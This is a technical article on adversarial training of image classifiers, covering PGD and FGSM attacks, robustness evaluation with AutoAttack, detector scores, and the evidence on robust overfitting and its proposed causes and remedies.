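# Overfitting in Adversarial Training: Robust Overfitting and Multi-Peaked Detector Scores

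## Adversarial training, detectors and three kinds of overfitting

Adversarial training fits a machine-learning model, usually a neural network, so that small deliberate changes to its inputs do not change its answers. Changes too slight for a person to see can make an image classifier mislabel an image it would otherwise label correctly. Researchers call an input altered in this way an adversarial example. During training, an algorithm repeatedly searches for such alterations, and the model learns from the altered inputs. Another defence leaves the classifier unchanged and adds a detector, a model that scores each input and flags it if the score passes a threshold.

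A classifier or detector overfits, in the ordinary sense, when it does well on the examples it learned from and worse on new ones. In adversarial training, a model can also fit the attack too closely. The best-documented problem is robust overfitting, which Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, found on all four image datasets they tried. Overfitting might also show up in a detector's scores, as several separate peaks in their distribution, but the evidence for this link is much thinner, and the robust overfitting results do not strengthen it.

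### The objective, and two attacks that approximate it

Write θ for the model's parameters, x for an input, y for its correct label and L for the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. Ordinary training looks for the θ with the lowest average loss. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put a worst case inside that average:

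min over θ of E(x, y) [ max over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here E is the average over the data, δ is the perturbation added to the input, and Δ is the set of perturbations the attacker can use. The inner maximization is the attack, and the outer minimization trains the model against it. *Adversarial Training*, a survey by Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), still gives this as the usual statement of the problem.

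Δ normally contains every δ no larger than a perturbation budget, ε, in a stated norm. In the maximum norm (ℓ∞), the size of δ is the largest change to any single pixel, so a budget of 8/255 lets every pixel change by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line length of δ, and the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. If the worst-case loss on an input is close to zero, no perturbation in Δ can fool the model on that input, but one outside Δ still might.

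For a neural network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly at reasonable cost, so training relies on approximations. The cheapest is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. It computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, which gives the effect on the loss of a tiny change to each pixel. It then discards everything but the signs and moves every pixel by the full budget:

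δ = ε · sign(∇x L(θ, x, y))

A linear classifier with two input features shows how FGSM works. Suppose its weights are w = (2, −1), and it outputs +1 when w·x is positive and −1 when w·x is negative. The input x = (0.5, 0.2) has the label +1. Its margin, the label times w·x, is 2 × 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.8, so the output is correct. The loss rises when the first feature decreases or the second increases, so FGSM subtracts ε from the first and adds ε to the second. With ε = 0.1, the input becomes (0.4, 0.3) and the margin drops to 0.5. With ε = 0.3, the input becomes (0.2, 0.5) and the margin drops to −0.1, so the output is wrong.

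No other perturbation within the same budget lowers the margin more. The worst perturbation in the maximum norm lowers it by ε times the sum of the absolute weights, which is 3ε here, so the answer flips once ε exceeds 0.8/3, or about 0.27. FGSM finds this perturbation exactly because each component of the gradient has the same sign everywhere. If an input has n features and the weights have average size m, the margin falls by εmn, which grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. This may be why small changes to images so easily fool classifiers. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, its error rate was 1.6% on clean images and 99% under FGSM with ε = 0.25, for pixel values between 0 and 1.

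The loss of a deep network bends, so the gradient at x can be a poor guide to the loss a full ε away. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, set out the training loop for each example as follows:

1. Start with δ at zero, or at a random point in the allowed set.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ and move δ by a small step α along its sign.
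3. Project δ back into the allowed set. In the maximum norm this means clipping each coordinate to the range from −ε to ε.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until N steps are complete.
5. Update θ by gradient descent on the loss at x + δ.

In the linear example with ε = 0.1 and α = 0.04, the first coordinate of δ goes to −0.04, then −0.08, then −0.12, and the projection returns it to −0.1. PGD ends at the same point FGSM reaches in one step. On a network, the two can end up far apart. PGD searches better, but training with N PGD steps typically takes about N times as long as standard training.

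Step 5 treats the perturbation as fixed, although a different θ would have a different worst perturbation. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions and exact maxima. Real networks are not smooth everywhere and PGD finds only approximate maxima, so Mądry and colleagues relied on experiments. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This is decent evidence that PGD comes close to the best a gradient-based attack can do, but they acknowledged that it does not rule out isolated perturbations with much higher loss.

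### Robust error depends on the attack

Robust error is the share of inputs that a model misclassifies under a stated attack, and robust accuracy is one minus this. The attack must be stated because the same model has lower robust accuracy when the attack searches more effectively. One network that Mądry and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps.

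An attack can underestimate a model's worst-case loss but never overestimate it, because it finds either the worst perturbation or a milder one. In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) call the gap between the measured loss and the true worst case the model's obscurity to that attack. They contrast this with ordinary testing, where the loss on held-out data is an unbiased estimate. The gap can be very large. PixelDefend, a defence built on a generative model of images, kept 75% accuracy under the original style of evaluation but less than 10% under their stronger attack.

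A model can also defeat an attack without becoming robust. When a network gives the correct class a probability that rounds to 1, the gradient of the usual cross-entropy loss rounds to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020) showed this in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* by dividing one CIFAR-10 model's raw outputs by a constant, which left its answers unchanged but allowed PGD to work. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that 7 of 9 early defences at one leading conference relied on unusable gradients. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) wrote in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that other researchers quickly showed most papers proposing defences to be incorrect.

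Croce and Hein's answer was AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that needs no tuning for each new model. Two are versions of PGD with an automatic step size, one using cross-entropy and the other a loss that stays the same when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. An input counts as broken if any of the four succeeds. On 49 models from published defence papers, AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and for 13 models the difference was more than 10 percentage points. For one of those 13, the original paper had reported 31.4%, while the cross-entropy version of PGD alone gave 89.5% and AutoAttack gave zero.

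AutoAttack is still only a set of attacks, so the robust accuracy it measures is an upper bound on the true value. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) object in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the standard benchmark uses it at a single ε and for few norms, without checking how far the result is from the worst case. They prefer to plot robust accuracy against ε, because two models' curves can cross. When they varied ε for CIFAR-10 models in the ℓ2 norm, 17 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking.

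The other choice behind a published figure is which version of the model to test. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training. The final checkpoint is the one saved at the end, and the best checkpoint is the one with the lowest robust error on held-out data. Picking the best checkpoint by its error on the test set makes the result look better than it should, because the test set has then helped to choose the model. A validation set, made up of examples kept out of training and used only for such choices, avoids this problem. Rice and colleagues set aside 1,000 CIFAR-10 images as a validation set, and the checkpoint they picked with it had a robust test error of 46.9%, only 0.2 percentage points above the 46.7% of the best checkpoint on the test set.

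The validation examples need to be adversarial too. In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that one of their networks' clean validation error had levelled off while its adversarial validation error had not, and they used the adversarial error to decide when to stop training.

### From a detector's score to a decision

Suppose a detector gives each input a score, with higher scores meaning greater suspicion, and flags inputs that score above a chosen threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that it flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of clean inputs that it flags. If three attacked images score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four clean ones score 0.6, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, a threshold of 0.65 catches two of the three attacks and flags no clean images. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three attacks but also flags half of the clean images.

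The AUC, or area under the ROC curve, summarizes a detector's performance over all thresholds. The ROC curve plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold changes, and the area under it equals the probability that a random attacked input scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting as half. The example has 12 pairs of one attacked and one clean image, and the attacked image scores higher in 10 of them, so the AUC is 10/12, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

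AUC depends only on the order of the scores. The score distribution also shows how often each score occurs on a given set of inputs, and so where the peaks (local maxima) are. Two detectors can have the same AUC but quite different peaks.

Published rates need to be read carefully. *Adversarial Example Detection and Classification with Asymmetrical Adversarial Training* (Yin, Rohde and Kolouri, 2019) treats natural inputs as the positive class, so its false-positive rate is the share of attacked inputs that the detector accepts as natural. It counts only perturbed images that fool the classifier, because some perturbations within the budget fail to.

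The attacker's knowledge matters as much for a detector as for a classifier. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence, so against a detector it has to fool the classifier and also keep the score on the side of the threshold where the detector accepts the input. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, one of the systems that Yin and colleagues built caught every adversarial example aimed at the classifier alone, but it did worst against an attack aimed at the classifier and detectors together.

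### Three kinds of overfitting

| Kind | What the model has fitted too closely | Held-out test that exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Robust overfitting | The training examples | The same attack on new inputs |
| Catastrophic overfitting | The single attack step used in training | A stronger, multi-step attack |
| Attack-specific overfitting | The kind or size of perturbation used in training | A different kind or size of attack |

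In robust overfitting, robust error on test data rises while robust loss on training data keeps falling. The attack is the same throughout, so the overfitting can't be detected from the training data. In standard deep learning, by contrast, test loss generally keeps falling along with training loss.

Catastrophic overfitting, a term from Wong and colleagues, is a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks while robustness to the single-step training attack stays high. Running PGD on a small batch of training images is enough to detect it. Rice and colleagues treat it as separate from robust overfitting, with good reason, because FGSM training that avoids the sudden collapse can still show robust overfitting if it continues long enough.

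Attack-specific overfitting occurs when a classifier is robust to the perturbations it was trained on but not to others. Yin and colleagues tested an MNIST classifier trained at ε = 0.3 in the maximum norm. Its error was 8% at that budget and 94.1% at 0.4. Some increase is inevitable, because the larger budget includes every perturbation in the smaller one, but so large a jump suggests that the classifier's robustness barely extends beyond its training budget. Such a jump does not always occur; the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier trained at 8/255 rose from 53.1% to 70.9% when the budget grew to 12/255.

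The evidence on different kinds of perturbation is also mixed. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) reports that adversarially trained models defend effectively only against the attacks they trained on, though the paper promotes a rival defence. Mądry and colleagues found that their MNIST network, trained against ℓ∞ perturbations, also resisted sizeable ℓ2 perturbations. They measured this with PGD, so a stronger attack might have shown less robustness. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests the question more broadly by training models against ℓ∞ perturbations and evaluating them on 23 types of perturbation, including ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks and common, non-adversarial ones.

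"Overfitting" is a looser term here than in the other two cases. A model trained at ε = 0.3 that fails at 0.4 may have solved the min-max problem well, in which case the fault lies in the choice of Δ. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (2025) draws a related distinction between robustness to several attacks known in advance and robustness to attacks the defender did not foresee. A defender can train on known attacks, but robustness to unforeseen ones has to be tested with perturbations that were not used in training.

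## How robust test error rises while training error falls

The best-known example of robust overfitting is a single training run on CIFAR-10. Rice and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet, a convolutional network with extra-wide layers, against 10-step PGD in the maximum norm, with ε = 8/255 and steps of 2/255. They trained it for 200 epochs, or passes through the training images. They started the learning rate, which sets the size of each parameter update, at 0.1 and divided it by 10 at epoch 100 and again at 150.

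Robust test error fell to 43.2% shortly after the first learning-rate cut. It then climbed, averaging 51.4% over the last five epochs, while the robust loss on the training images kept falling. Under the same attack, the final model misclassified about 820 more of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images than the best checkpoint did. Rice and colleagues add in the notes accompanying their code that training for a single epoch after the first cut often gives the lowest robust error of the whole run.

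Clean test error, by contrast, fell slightly, from 13.9% at the best checkpoint to 13.4% at the end, so clean error alone would have suggested that the model was still improving. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines this divergence between clean and robust error image by image. It finds that the final model still correctly classifies the unperturbed versions of test images that resist attack at the best checkpoint but not at the last one, even though a small perturbation is now enough to change its prediction.

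### The gap on four datasets

Rice and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN (photographs of house numbers), CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes), using both ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. Robust test error rose in all eight cases.

| Dataset | Norm and ε | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Rise (points) | Change in clean error (points) |
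|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 39.0 | 45.6 | 6.6 | −0.2 |
| SVHN | ℓ2, 128/255 | 25.2 | 26.4 | 1.2 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 43.2 | 51.4 | 8.2 | −0.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 28.4 | 31.1 | 2.7 | −0.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 71.9 | 78.6 | 6.7 | −1.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | ℓ2, 128/255 | 56.8 | 62.5 | 5.7 | +2.4 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 62.7 | 85.5 | 22.8 | +13.5 |
| ImageNet | ℓ2 (see below) | 63.0 | 94.8 | 31.8 | +23.1 |

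The ImageNet rows show the direction of the effect clearly enough, but not its exact size. Rice and colleagues continued training two publicly released robust models instead of starting from scratch. The ℓ∞ model began at 66.4% robust error, improved to 62.7% at its best checkpoint and then deteriorated. The ℓ2 model barely changed until they lowered its learning rate to 0.001. Both curves were very noisy, and the final ℓ∞ figure has a standard deviation of almost 9 points across the last five epochs. Clean error also rose steeply, which did not happen in most of the other runs, so the deterioration was not limited to robustness. The paper also gives three different values for the ℓ2 budget on ImageNet (76/255, 128/255 and 3).

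The "rise" column is the gap between the best and final error, now a common measure of robust overfitting. It is biased slightly upward because the best error is the minimum of many noisy measurements, while the final error is an average over the last five epochs. The gap would therefore be slightly above zero even if the model's true error had stopped changing. This bias hardly matters for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞ attack, where the rise is 8.2 points and the standard deviation of the error over the last five epochs is 0.4. It matters much more when the error varies widely from one epoch to the next.

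Another measure, the robust generalization gap, compares training and test data at a single point in training. *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) defines it as robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set, both under the same attack. A smaller gap is not always better. A model with 80% robust accuracy in training and 50% in testing has a gap of 30 points, while a model with 45% on both has no gap but is less robust. The best-to-final gap has a similar weakness, because a model that never becomes robust has little robustness to lose. Either gap is informative only alongside the robust error.

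### How much of the reported progress was early stopping

Early stopping, an old technique, means using a checkpoint from before test error starts to rise. It makes little difference in standard deep learning, because the best checkpoint is usually close to the last, but in adversarial training it makes enough difference to change which method looks best.

Rice and colleagues showed this with TRADES, a 2019 training method that balances clean error against robust error. Its published robust error on CIFAR-10 was 43.4% at ε = 8/255, which researchers generally regarded as a substantial improvement over plain PGD training. When they ran the public TRADES code to the end of a longer schedule, robust test error was 44.1% at the best checkpoint and 50.6% at the end. The published schedule cut the learning rate at epochs 75 and 90 and ended at epoch 100, but the public code stopped at epoch 76,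 one epoch after the first cut. The best checkpoint in their reproduction came at that same point.

They then also selected the best checkpoint for plain PGD training. With the same Wide ResNet and the same 20-step PGD attack for evaluation, that checkpoint had a robust error of 42.3%, about one percentage point lower than the published TRADES result. Under their own, slightly stronger attack, robust error was 43.2% for PGD and 45.0% for TRADES. The apparent advantage of TRADES over PGD therefore seems to have come mostly from when training stopped.

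The paper also attributes virtually all recent algorithmic gains over PGD training to the same cause. The evidence for that is weaker, because TRADES is the only competing method that Rice and colleagues retrained in this way. However, a later check with a stronger attack did support the strength of the simple baseline. Rice and colleagues report that their early-stopped PGD model ranked fifth when the developers of AutoAttack evaluated published CIFAR-10 defences in April 2020, and first among defences that used no additional data.

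TRADES overfits in most of the settings Rice and colleagues tried. They trained two network sizes on two schedules against ℓ∞ perturbations, and robust test error rose late in training for every combination except the smaller network on the shorter schedule. They think the short schedule acted as early stopping and the small network had less capacity to overfit.

### Changing the learning-rate schedule

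Because robust error turned upward just after a cut in the learning rate, the abrupt cut might have been the cause. To test this, Rice and colleagues trained a smaller network, a pre-activation ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with several schedules:

- The standard schedule kept the learning rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs, then used 0.01 for 50 epochs and 0.001 for the last 50.
- A gradual schedule lowered the rate by 0.01 every 50 epochs, over 500 epochs in total.
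- A linear schedule held the rate at 0.1 for 100 epochs, lowered it steadily to 0.01 over the next 50 and kept it there.
- A cosine schedule brought the rate from 0.1 to zero along a smooth curve over 200 epochs.
- A cyclic schedule raised the rate from zero to 0.2 during the first two-fifths of training and then brought it back to zero.

The smoother schedules produced smoother curves, but the networks still overfitted, and none of their best checkpoints was as good as the standard schedule's best. A sudden cut in the learning rate seems to produce a brief improvement that a gradual decline does not. Only the cyclic schedule reached its best checkpoint near the end of training. Extending it to 300 epochs raised both its best and final error.

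The SVHN results are another reason to think that robust overfitting doesn't require a cut in the learning rate. Training started at a learning rate of 0.01, and robust error began to rise before any cut, after the ninth epoch in the ℓ2 run. Rice and colleagues suggest that the starting rate was already low enough for robust overfitting to begin.

Tuning the standard schedule reduced robust error only slightly. With the standard schedule, the ResNet-18's best checkpoint had a robust error of 46.7%. Making the first learning-rate cut at epoch 60, 70, 80 or 90 instead raised this to between 46.9% and 47.4%, and starting at a learning rate of 0.5 raised it to 51.0%. Cutting the rate to 0.006 instead of 0.01 helped most, lowering the error to 46.0%, but the network still overfitted afterwards.

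A short enough training schedule can avoid robust overfitting by ending before it starts. With FGSM training and a 50-epoch cyclic schedule, the final model had a robust error of 53.2%. With the standard 200-epoch schedule, the best FGSM checkpoint had a robust error of 53.7%, and the final model had 59.8%. If the schedule is too short, however, the model will be undertrained. Choosing the schedule's length is another form of early stopping and requires the same validation data.

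### Model width and double descent

Large neural networks often do not overfit, although classical statistics predicts that models with too many parameters will. In one description of their behaviour, called double descent, test error first falls as a model grows, then rises around the size at which the model can just fit all its training data, and then falls again. Longer training can also count as added complexity, because it lets a network fit its data more closely. On that view, robust overfitting is puzzling, because robust test error keeps rising with more training instead of falling again.

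Rice and colleagues trained 28-layer Wide ResNets of many widths to separate the effect of model size from that of training time. The final models' robust test error followed a double-descent curve as width increased. The second descent began at a width factor of about 5, well before the networks were large enough to fit all the adversarial training examples. The best checkpoints' error also kept falling as the networks grew.

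At every width, the final model still had a much higher robust test error than the best checkpoint. With a width factor of 10, the error was 43.2% at the best checkpoint and 51.4% at the end of training. With a factor of 20, the largest that the available hardware could handle, the corresponding errors were 41.8% and 48.8%. Doubling the width lowered both errors but reduced the gap only from 8.2 to 7.0 percentage points. At the end of training, the wider network was considerably less robust than the narrower one at its best checkpoint. Rice and colleagues concluded that double descent and robust overfitting are separate effects that can occur in the same network.

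*Label Noise in Adversarial Training* (2021) disputes this. It argues that robust overfitting is the early part of a double descent over epochs, and traces the rise to labels that no longer fit the perturbed images. If so, robust error should fall again with enough further training. The width experiments can't settle this, because a curve that is still rising when training stops doesn't show what would have happened later. They do show that double descent with larger networks does not remove the gap. For someone choosing a model, a second descent over epochs would matter only if it brought the error below that of the best early checkpoint. The experiments by Rice and colleagues give no reason to expect that, and even the 500-epoch schedule ended in robust overfitting.

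### Other remedies against early stopping

Rice and colleagues next tried five common remedies for overfitting on the ResNet-18, tuning those that needed it. The ℓ1 and ℓ2 penalties add a term to the loss that grows with the absolute values of the model's weights for ℓ1 and with their squares for ℓ2. These penalties are unrelated to the norm of the attack. Cutout masks a random square of each training image. Mixup trains on weighted averages of two images and their labels. The semi-supervised method uses an ordinary classifier to label 500,000 extra images and adds them to the training set.

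| Method | Best robust error (%) | Final robust error (%) | Final clean error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early stopping on a validation set | 46.7 | 46.9 | 18.2 |
| ℓ1 penalty | 48.6 | 53.0 | 15.9 |
| ℓ2 penalty | 46.4 | 55.2 or 51.4 | 15.7 |
| Cutout | 46.7 | 48.8 | 16.8 |
| Mixup | 46.3 | 49.1 | 23.3 |
| Semi-supervised data | 40.2 | 47.1 | 23.0 |

In the early-stopping row, "final" means the error at the checkpoint chosen using the validation set, while in the other rows it means the average error over the last five epochs. The paper gives two final errors for the ℓ2 penalty, 51.4% and 55.2%. The 8.8-point gap printed next to 51.4% fits only 55.2%, which also appears in the main text, so 55.2% is probably the intended value. Early stopping has a lower final error than either figure.

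The network still overfitted when the penalties were weak. Strong penalties stopped the overfitting and made training and test errors almost equal, but only because the network now fitted the training data badly too, and its final robust error was worse. Cutout behaved similarly. Even the best patch length, 14 pixels on images 32 pixels wide, only slowed the rise in robust error. With mixup, robust test error fell fairly steadily throughout training, but the curve was noisy and the final model was no more robust than an early-stopped one. Combining any of these four remedies with early stopping gave little or no benefit over early stopping alone.

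Semi-supervised data was the only addition that clearly helped. Rice and colleagues attribute its 6.9-point gap mainly to noise rather than severe overfitting. Robust test error varied over a range of almost 10 points from epoch to epoch, even after training error had levelled off, and the smoothed curve was nearly flat. The 40.2% figure is the lowest point of the curve on the test set, so a developer who chose a checkpoint using separate data would probably get a higher error. Still, it is 6.5 points below the best checkpoint without extra data, and a lucky epoch alone is unlikely to explain a difference that large.

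Early stopping sacrifices some clean accuracy, because clean error often keeps falling while robust error rises. In this comparison, the early-stopped model had a clean error of 18.2%, against 15.7% for the network with an ℓ2 penalty at the end of training. Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how likely an attack is. The later methods that average weights or soften labels are partly meant to avoid it.

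### Early stopping step by step

A developer can carry out early stopping as follows:

1. Before training, set aside some of the labelled images as a validation set.
2. Train on the remaining images with the chosen attack.
3. At the end of each epoch, attack the validation images using the current model, and record the robust error.
4. Save a copy of the model whenever this error is the lowest so far.
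5. Stop when the error has clearly been rising for some time, or at the end of the schedule, and keep the saved copy.
6. Evaluate that copy on the test set, preferably with a stronger attack such as AutoAttack.

The attack in step 3 has to be computed anew for each checkpoint, because perturbations that fooled an earlier version of the model may not fool the current one. It should also take several steps, even when training uses a single-step attack. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes an FGSM training run in which robust accuracy against 10-step PGD on validation images fell from 45% to 0.5% within one epoch. The model continued to resist FGSM, so validating with FGSM would not have revealed the drop.

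The stopping rule in step 5 should not stop training too early. On CIFAR-10 with the standard schedule, the best checkpoint comes shortly after the first learning rate cut, so a rule that stops at the first plateau may end training before that cut. Running the full schedule and then going back to the saved copy avoids this risk but wastes some computation.

Many published figures, including the 43.2% for the Wide ResNet and the best-checkpoint figures in the comparison with TRADES, come from using the test set in step 3. This makes them somewhat too favourable. For the ResNet-18, however, choosing the checkpoint on 1,000 validation images instead made the result only 0.2 points worse, and the validation curve closely followed the test curve.

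That difference is small even though 1,000 images give a fairly rough measurement. At an error rate of 47%, the standard error is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,000), or about 1.6 points. But developers compare checkpoints on the same validation images, so much of the sampling error cancels. The differences that matter most, such as the 8-point rise on CIFAR-10, are also much larger than 1.6 points. A set of this size will not reliably separate neighbouring checkpoints that differ by half a point, but choosing the wrong one does little harm.

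### Recent networks and optimizers

The effect persists in experiments from 2025 and 2026, although its size varies a great deal with the network and the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into parameter changes. Wei, Guo and Wang (2025), in *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs and found the best robust accuracy at epoch 108. When they varied the training budget from 2/255 to 8/255, overfitting was more severe at larger budgets and much less noticeable at 2/255.

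*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent measurements. Yan, Huang and colleagues trained five networks on CIFAR-10, including two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L, which treat an image as a sequence of patches. They trained for 100 epochs and cut the learning rate after one-third and two-thirds of training. The attack was 10-step PGD with automatic step sizes. They mainly compared stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the usual optimizer for adversarial training, with Muon, a newer optimizer that rebalances each matrix of updates so that no direction dominates. The table gives robust accuracy after ℓ∞ training at ε = 8/255, and a positive drop means the final model was less robust.

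| Network | Optimizer | Best checkpoint (%) | Final checkpoint (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | SGD | 45.81 | 41.73 | 4.08 |
| ResNet-18 | Muon | 43.86 | 43.68 | 0.18 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | SGD | 44.11 | 37.23 | 6.88 |
| Wide ResNet-34-10 | Muon | 46.71 | 43.81 | 2.90 |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | SGD | 41.12 | 39.17 | 1.95 |
| Wide ResNet-34-20 | Muon | 46.58 | 46.76 | −0.18 |
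| ViT-B | SGD | 30.97 | 26.15 | 4.82 |
| ViT-B | Muon | 30.36 | 19.93 | 10.43 |
| ViT-L | SGD | 34.26 | 25.61 | 8.65 |
| ViT-L | Muon | 31.79 | 23.03 | 8.76 |

With SGD, all five networks were less robust at their final checkpoint than at their best one, and the gap was largest on ViT-L (303 million parameters). Switching from convolutional networks to transformers therefore does not solve the problem. Muon nearly closed the gap on two of the convolutional networks but had a larger gap than SGD on ViT-B. Yan and colleagues conclude that Muon does not remove robust overfitting and that early stopping remains important. They do not report the spread over repeated runs, so differences of a few tenths of a point mean little. A final checkpoint can score higher than the "best" one because they chose the best on a small validation subset and measured both on the full test set.

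Two of the other optimizers show that a small gap can have different causes. AdamW, a popular choice for training transformers, had no gap on ViT-B, but only because training failed. Robust accuracy was 12.1% at the best checkpoint and 12.9% at the end, when guessing among ten classes would give 10%. With sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), which seeks parameters whose loss stays low when they shift slightly, a Wide ResNet-34-10 had a robust accuracy of 46.1% at the best checkpoint and 46.2% at the end. This result is much more convincing because the network was about as robust as the best Muon checkpoint. SAM also had no gap on ViT-B, but it may just have been learning more slowly, since the final model classified only 51.9% of clean images correctly, against 71.6% for SGD.

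*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports another exception, a method called BETA-AT that replaces the min-max problem with a bilevel one, in which the attack and the training have different objectives. On CIFAR-10, BETA-AT did about as well as standard methods when each used its best validation checkpoint, and significantly better when each used its last. Its advantage therefore came from not deteriorating after its best checkpoint, so a developer who already uses early stopping would gain little robustness from it.

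The gap was also large on ImageNet, where Yan and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. With SGD, its accuracy against ℓ∞ attacks fell from 22.2% at the best checkpoint to 8.4% at the end, and its clean accuracy fell from 56.0% to 51.0%. They tested only 2,000 images, but a fall of almost 14 points is far larger than the sampling error. Rice and colleagues also saw clean and robust performance decline together on ImageNet.

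Training on more than one kind of attack also makes it harder to say which checkpoint is best. Yan and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet-34-20 with Muon on both ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks. Between its best and final checkpoints, its ℓ∞ accuracy fell only from 40.0% to 37.9%, but its ℓ1 accuracy fell from 47.7% to 11.1%. For a Wide ResNet-34-10 trained with SGD on ℓ2 attacks, ℓ2 accuracy was lower at the best checkpoint (54.0%) than at the end of training (62.3%), because they had picked that checkpoint by ℓ∞ accuracy. For models that have to resist several kinds of attack, they recommend choosing the checkpoint by union accuracy, the share of validation images that the model classifies correctly under every attack.

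## Why robust overfitting happens

Researchers have proposed several explanations for robust overfitting but have not agreed on one. A good explanation should account for three observations: robust overfitting is rare in standard training, it is much milder with small perturbation budgets than with large ones, and on CIFAR-10 it usually begins soon after the learning rate drops. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* names sharp loss landscapes and memorization of non-robust examples as the key factors in experimental work. *Does Order Matter* (2026) also lists theories about the stability of the training algorithm and how training progresses.

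Most explanations of robust overfitting come with a remedy, and most of the remedies reduce it. That alone is weak evidence for the explanations, because many ways of keeping a network from fitting its training data too closely will narrow the gap between the best and final checkpoints. Experiments that change one suspected cause at a time and tests of predictions unique to one explanation are more informative.

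### Memorizing overconfident labels

A training label is usually "one-hot", meaning that it gives one class a probability of 1 and every other class 0. *Exploring Memorization in Adversarial Training* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2022) argues that one-hot labels cause robust overfitting. Some images lie close to the boundary between two classes, and a perturbation within the budget can move them across it. The label may be right for the original image, but a probability of 1 is too high for the perturbed one. On this account, the network fits the easier examples first and later memorizes the hard ones with their overconfident labels, which makes it less robust on new images.

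Dong and colleagues first checked whether networks have enough capacity to memorize adversarial examples. They gave the CIFAR-10 training images random labels, so that nothing the network learned could apply to other images, and trained a Wide ResNet against 10-step PGD at ε = 8/255. Plain PGD training failed to converge, but TRADES reached nearly 100% accuracy on the randomly labelled images, both clean and attacked. Data augmentation, weight decay and dropout made little difference. The network clearly had enough capacity, so PGD training must have failed because of the optimization.

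Dong and colleagues trace PGD training's failure to converge on random labels to unstable gradients. A small change in the parameters can change which perturbation is worst, which makes the gradient jump. They prove that, between two sets of parameters, the gradient of the adversarial loss can change by up to 2εK more than the gradient of the clean loss, where K is the rate at which the gradient changes with the input. TRADES does converge on random labels. It has a separate loss term for clean images, and the network memorizes those images first. PGD training also converged when Dong and colleagues started it on the clean loss and gradually shifted the weight to the adversarial loss.

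None of this shows that memorization causes robust overfitting when the labels are real. They offer two observations to support that claim. First, robust overfitting did not occur at small perturbation budgets, where one-hot labels should be more appropriate. Second, two networks trained from different random seeds ranked the training images by adversarial loss in much the same order, with a Kendall rank correlation of 0.85 (1 would mean identical rankings). The correlation is good evidence that the same images are hard for different networks, but it isn't evidence that their labels are unsuitable or that memorizing those labels causes robust overfitting.

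*On the Impact of Hard Adversarial Instances on Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021) tests the role of hard examples more directly by training ResNet-18 networks on subsets of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. PGD training produced no robust overfitting on the 10,000 easiest images, some on a random selection, and the most on the 10,000 hardest. Standard training and FGSM training did not produce severe overfitting in the same experiment. The paper still concludes that hard examples can help adversarial training if the method adapts to them.

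Dong and colleagues propose temporal ensembling as a remedy. It keeps a running average of the network's predictions for each training image. At each epoch, the new average is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the current prediction. The loss includes a penalty for the squared distance between this average and the prediction on the adversarial example. If predictions for an image have had low confidence for many epochs, the penalty discourages a sudden jump in confidence. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, AutoAttack accuracy under plain PGD training fell from 47.7% at the best checkpoint to 41.8% at the end of training. With temporal ensembling, it fell from 50.6% to 49.6%.

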